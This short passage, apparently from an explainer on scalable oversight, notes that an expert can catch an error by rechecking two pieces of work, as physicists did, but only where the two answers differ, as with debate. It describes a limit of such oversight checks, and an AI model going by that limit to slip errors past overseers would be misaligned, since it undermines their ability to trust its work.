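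An expert can still find the error by rechecking both pieces of work, as the physicists did. This takes time and, as with debate, happens only where the two answers differ.
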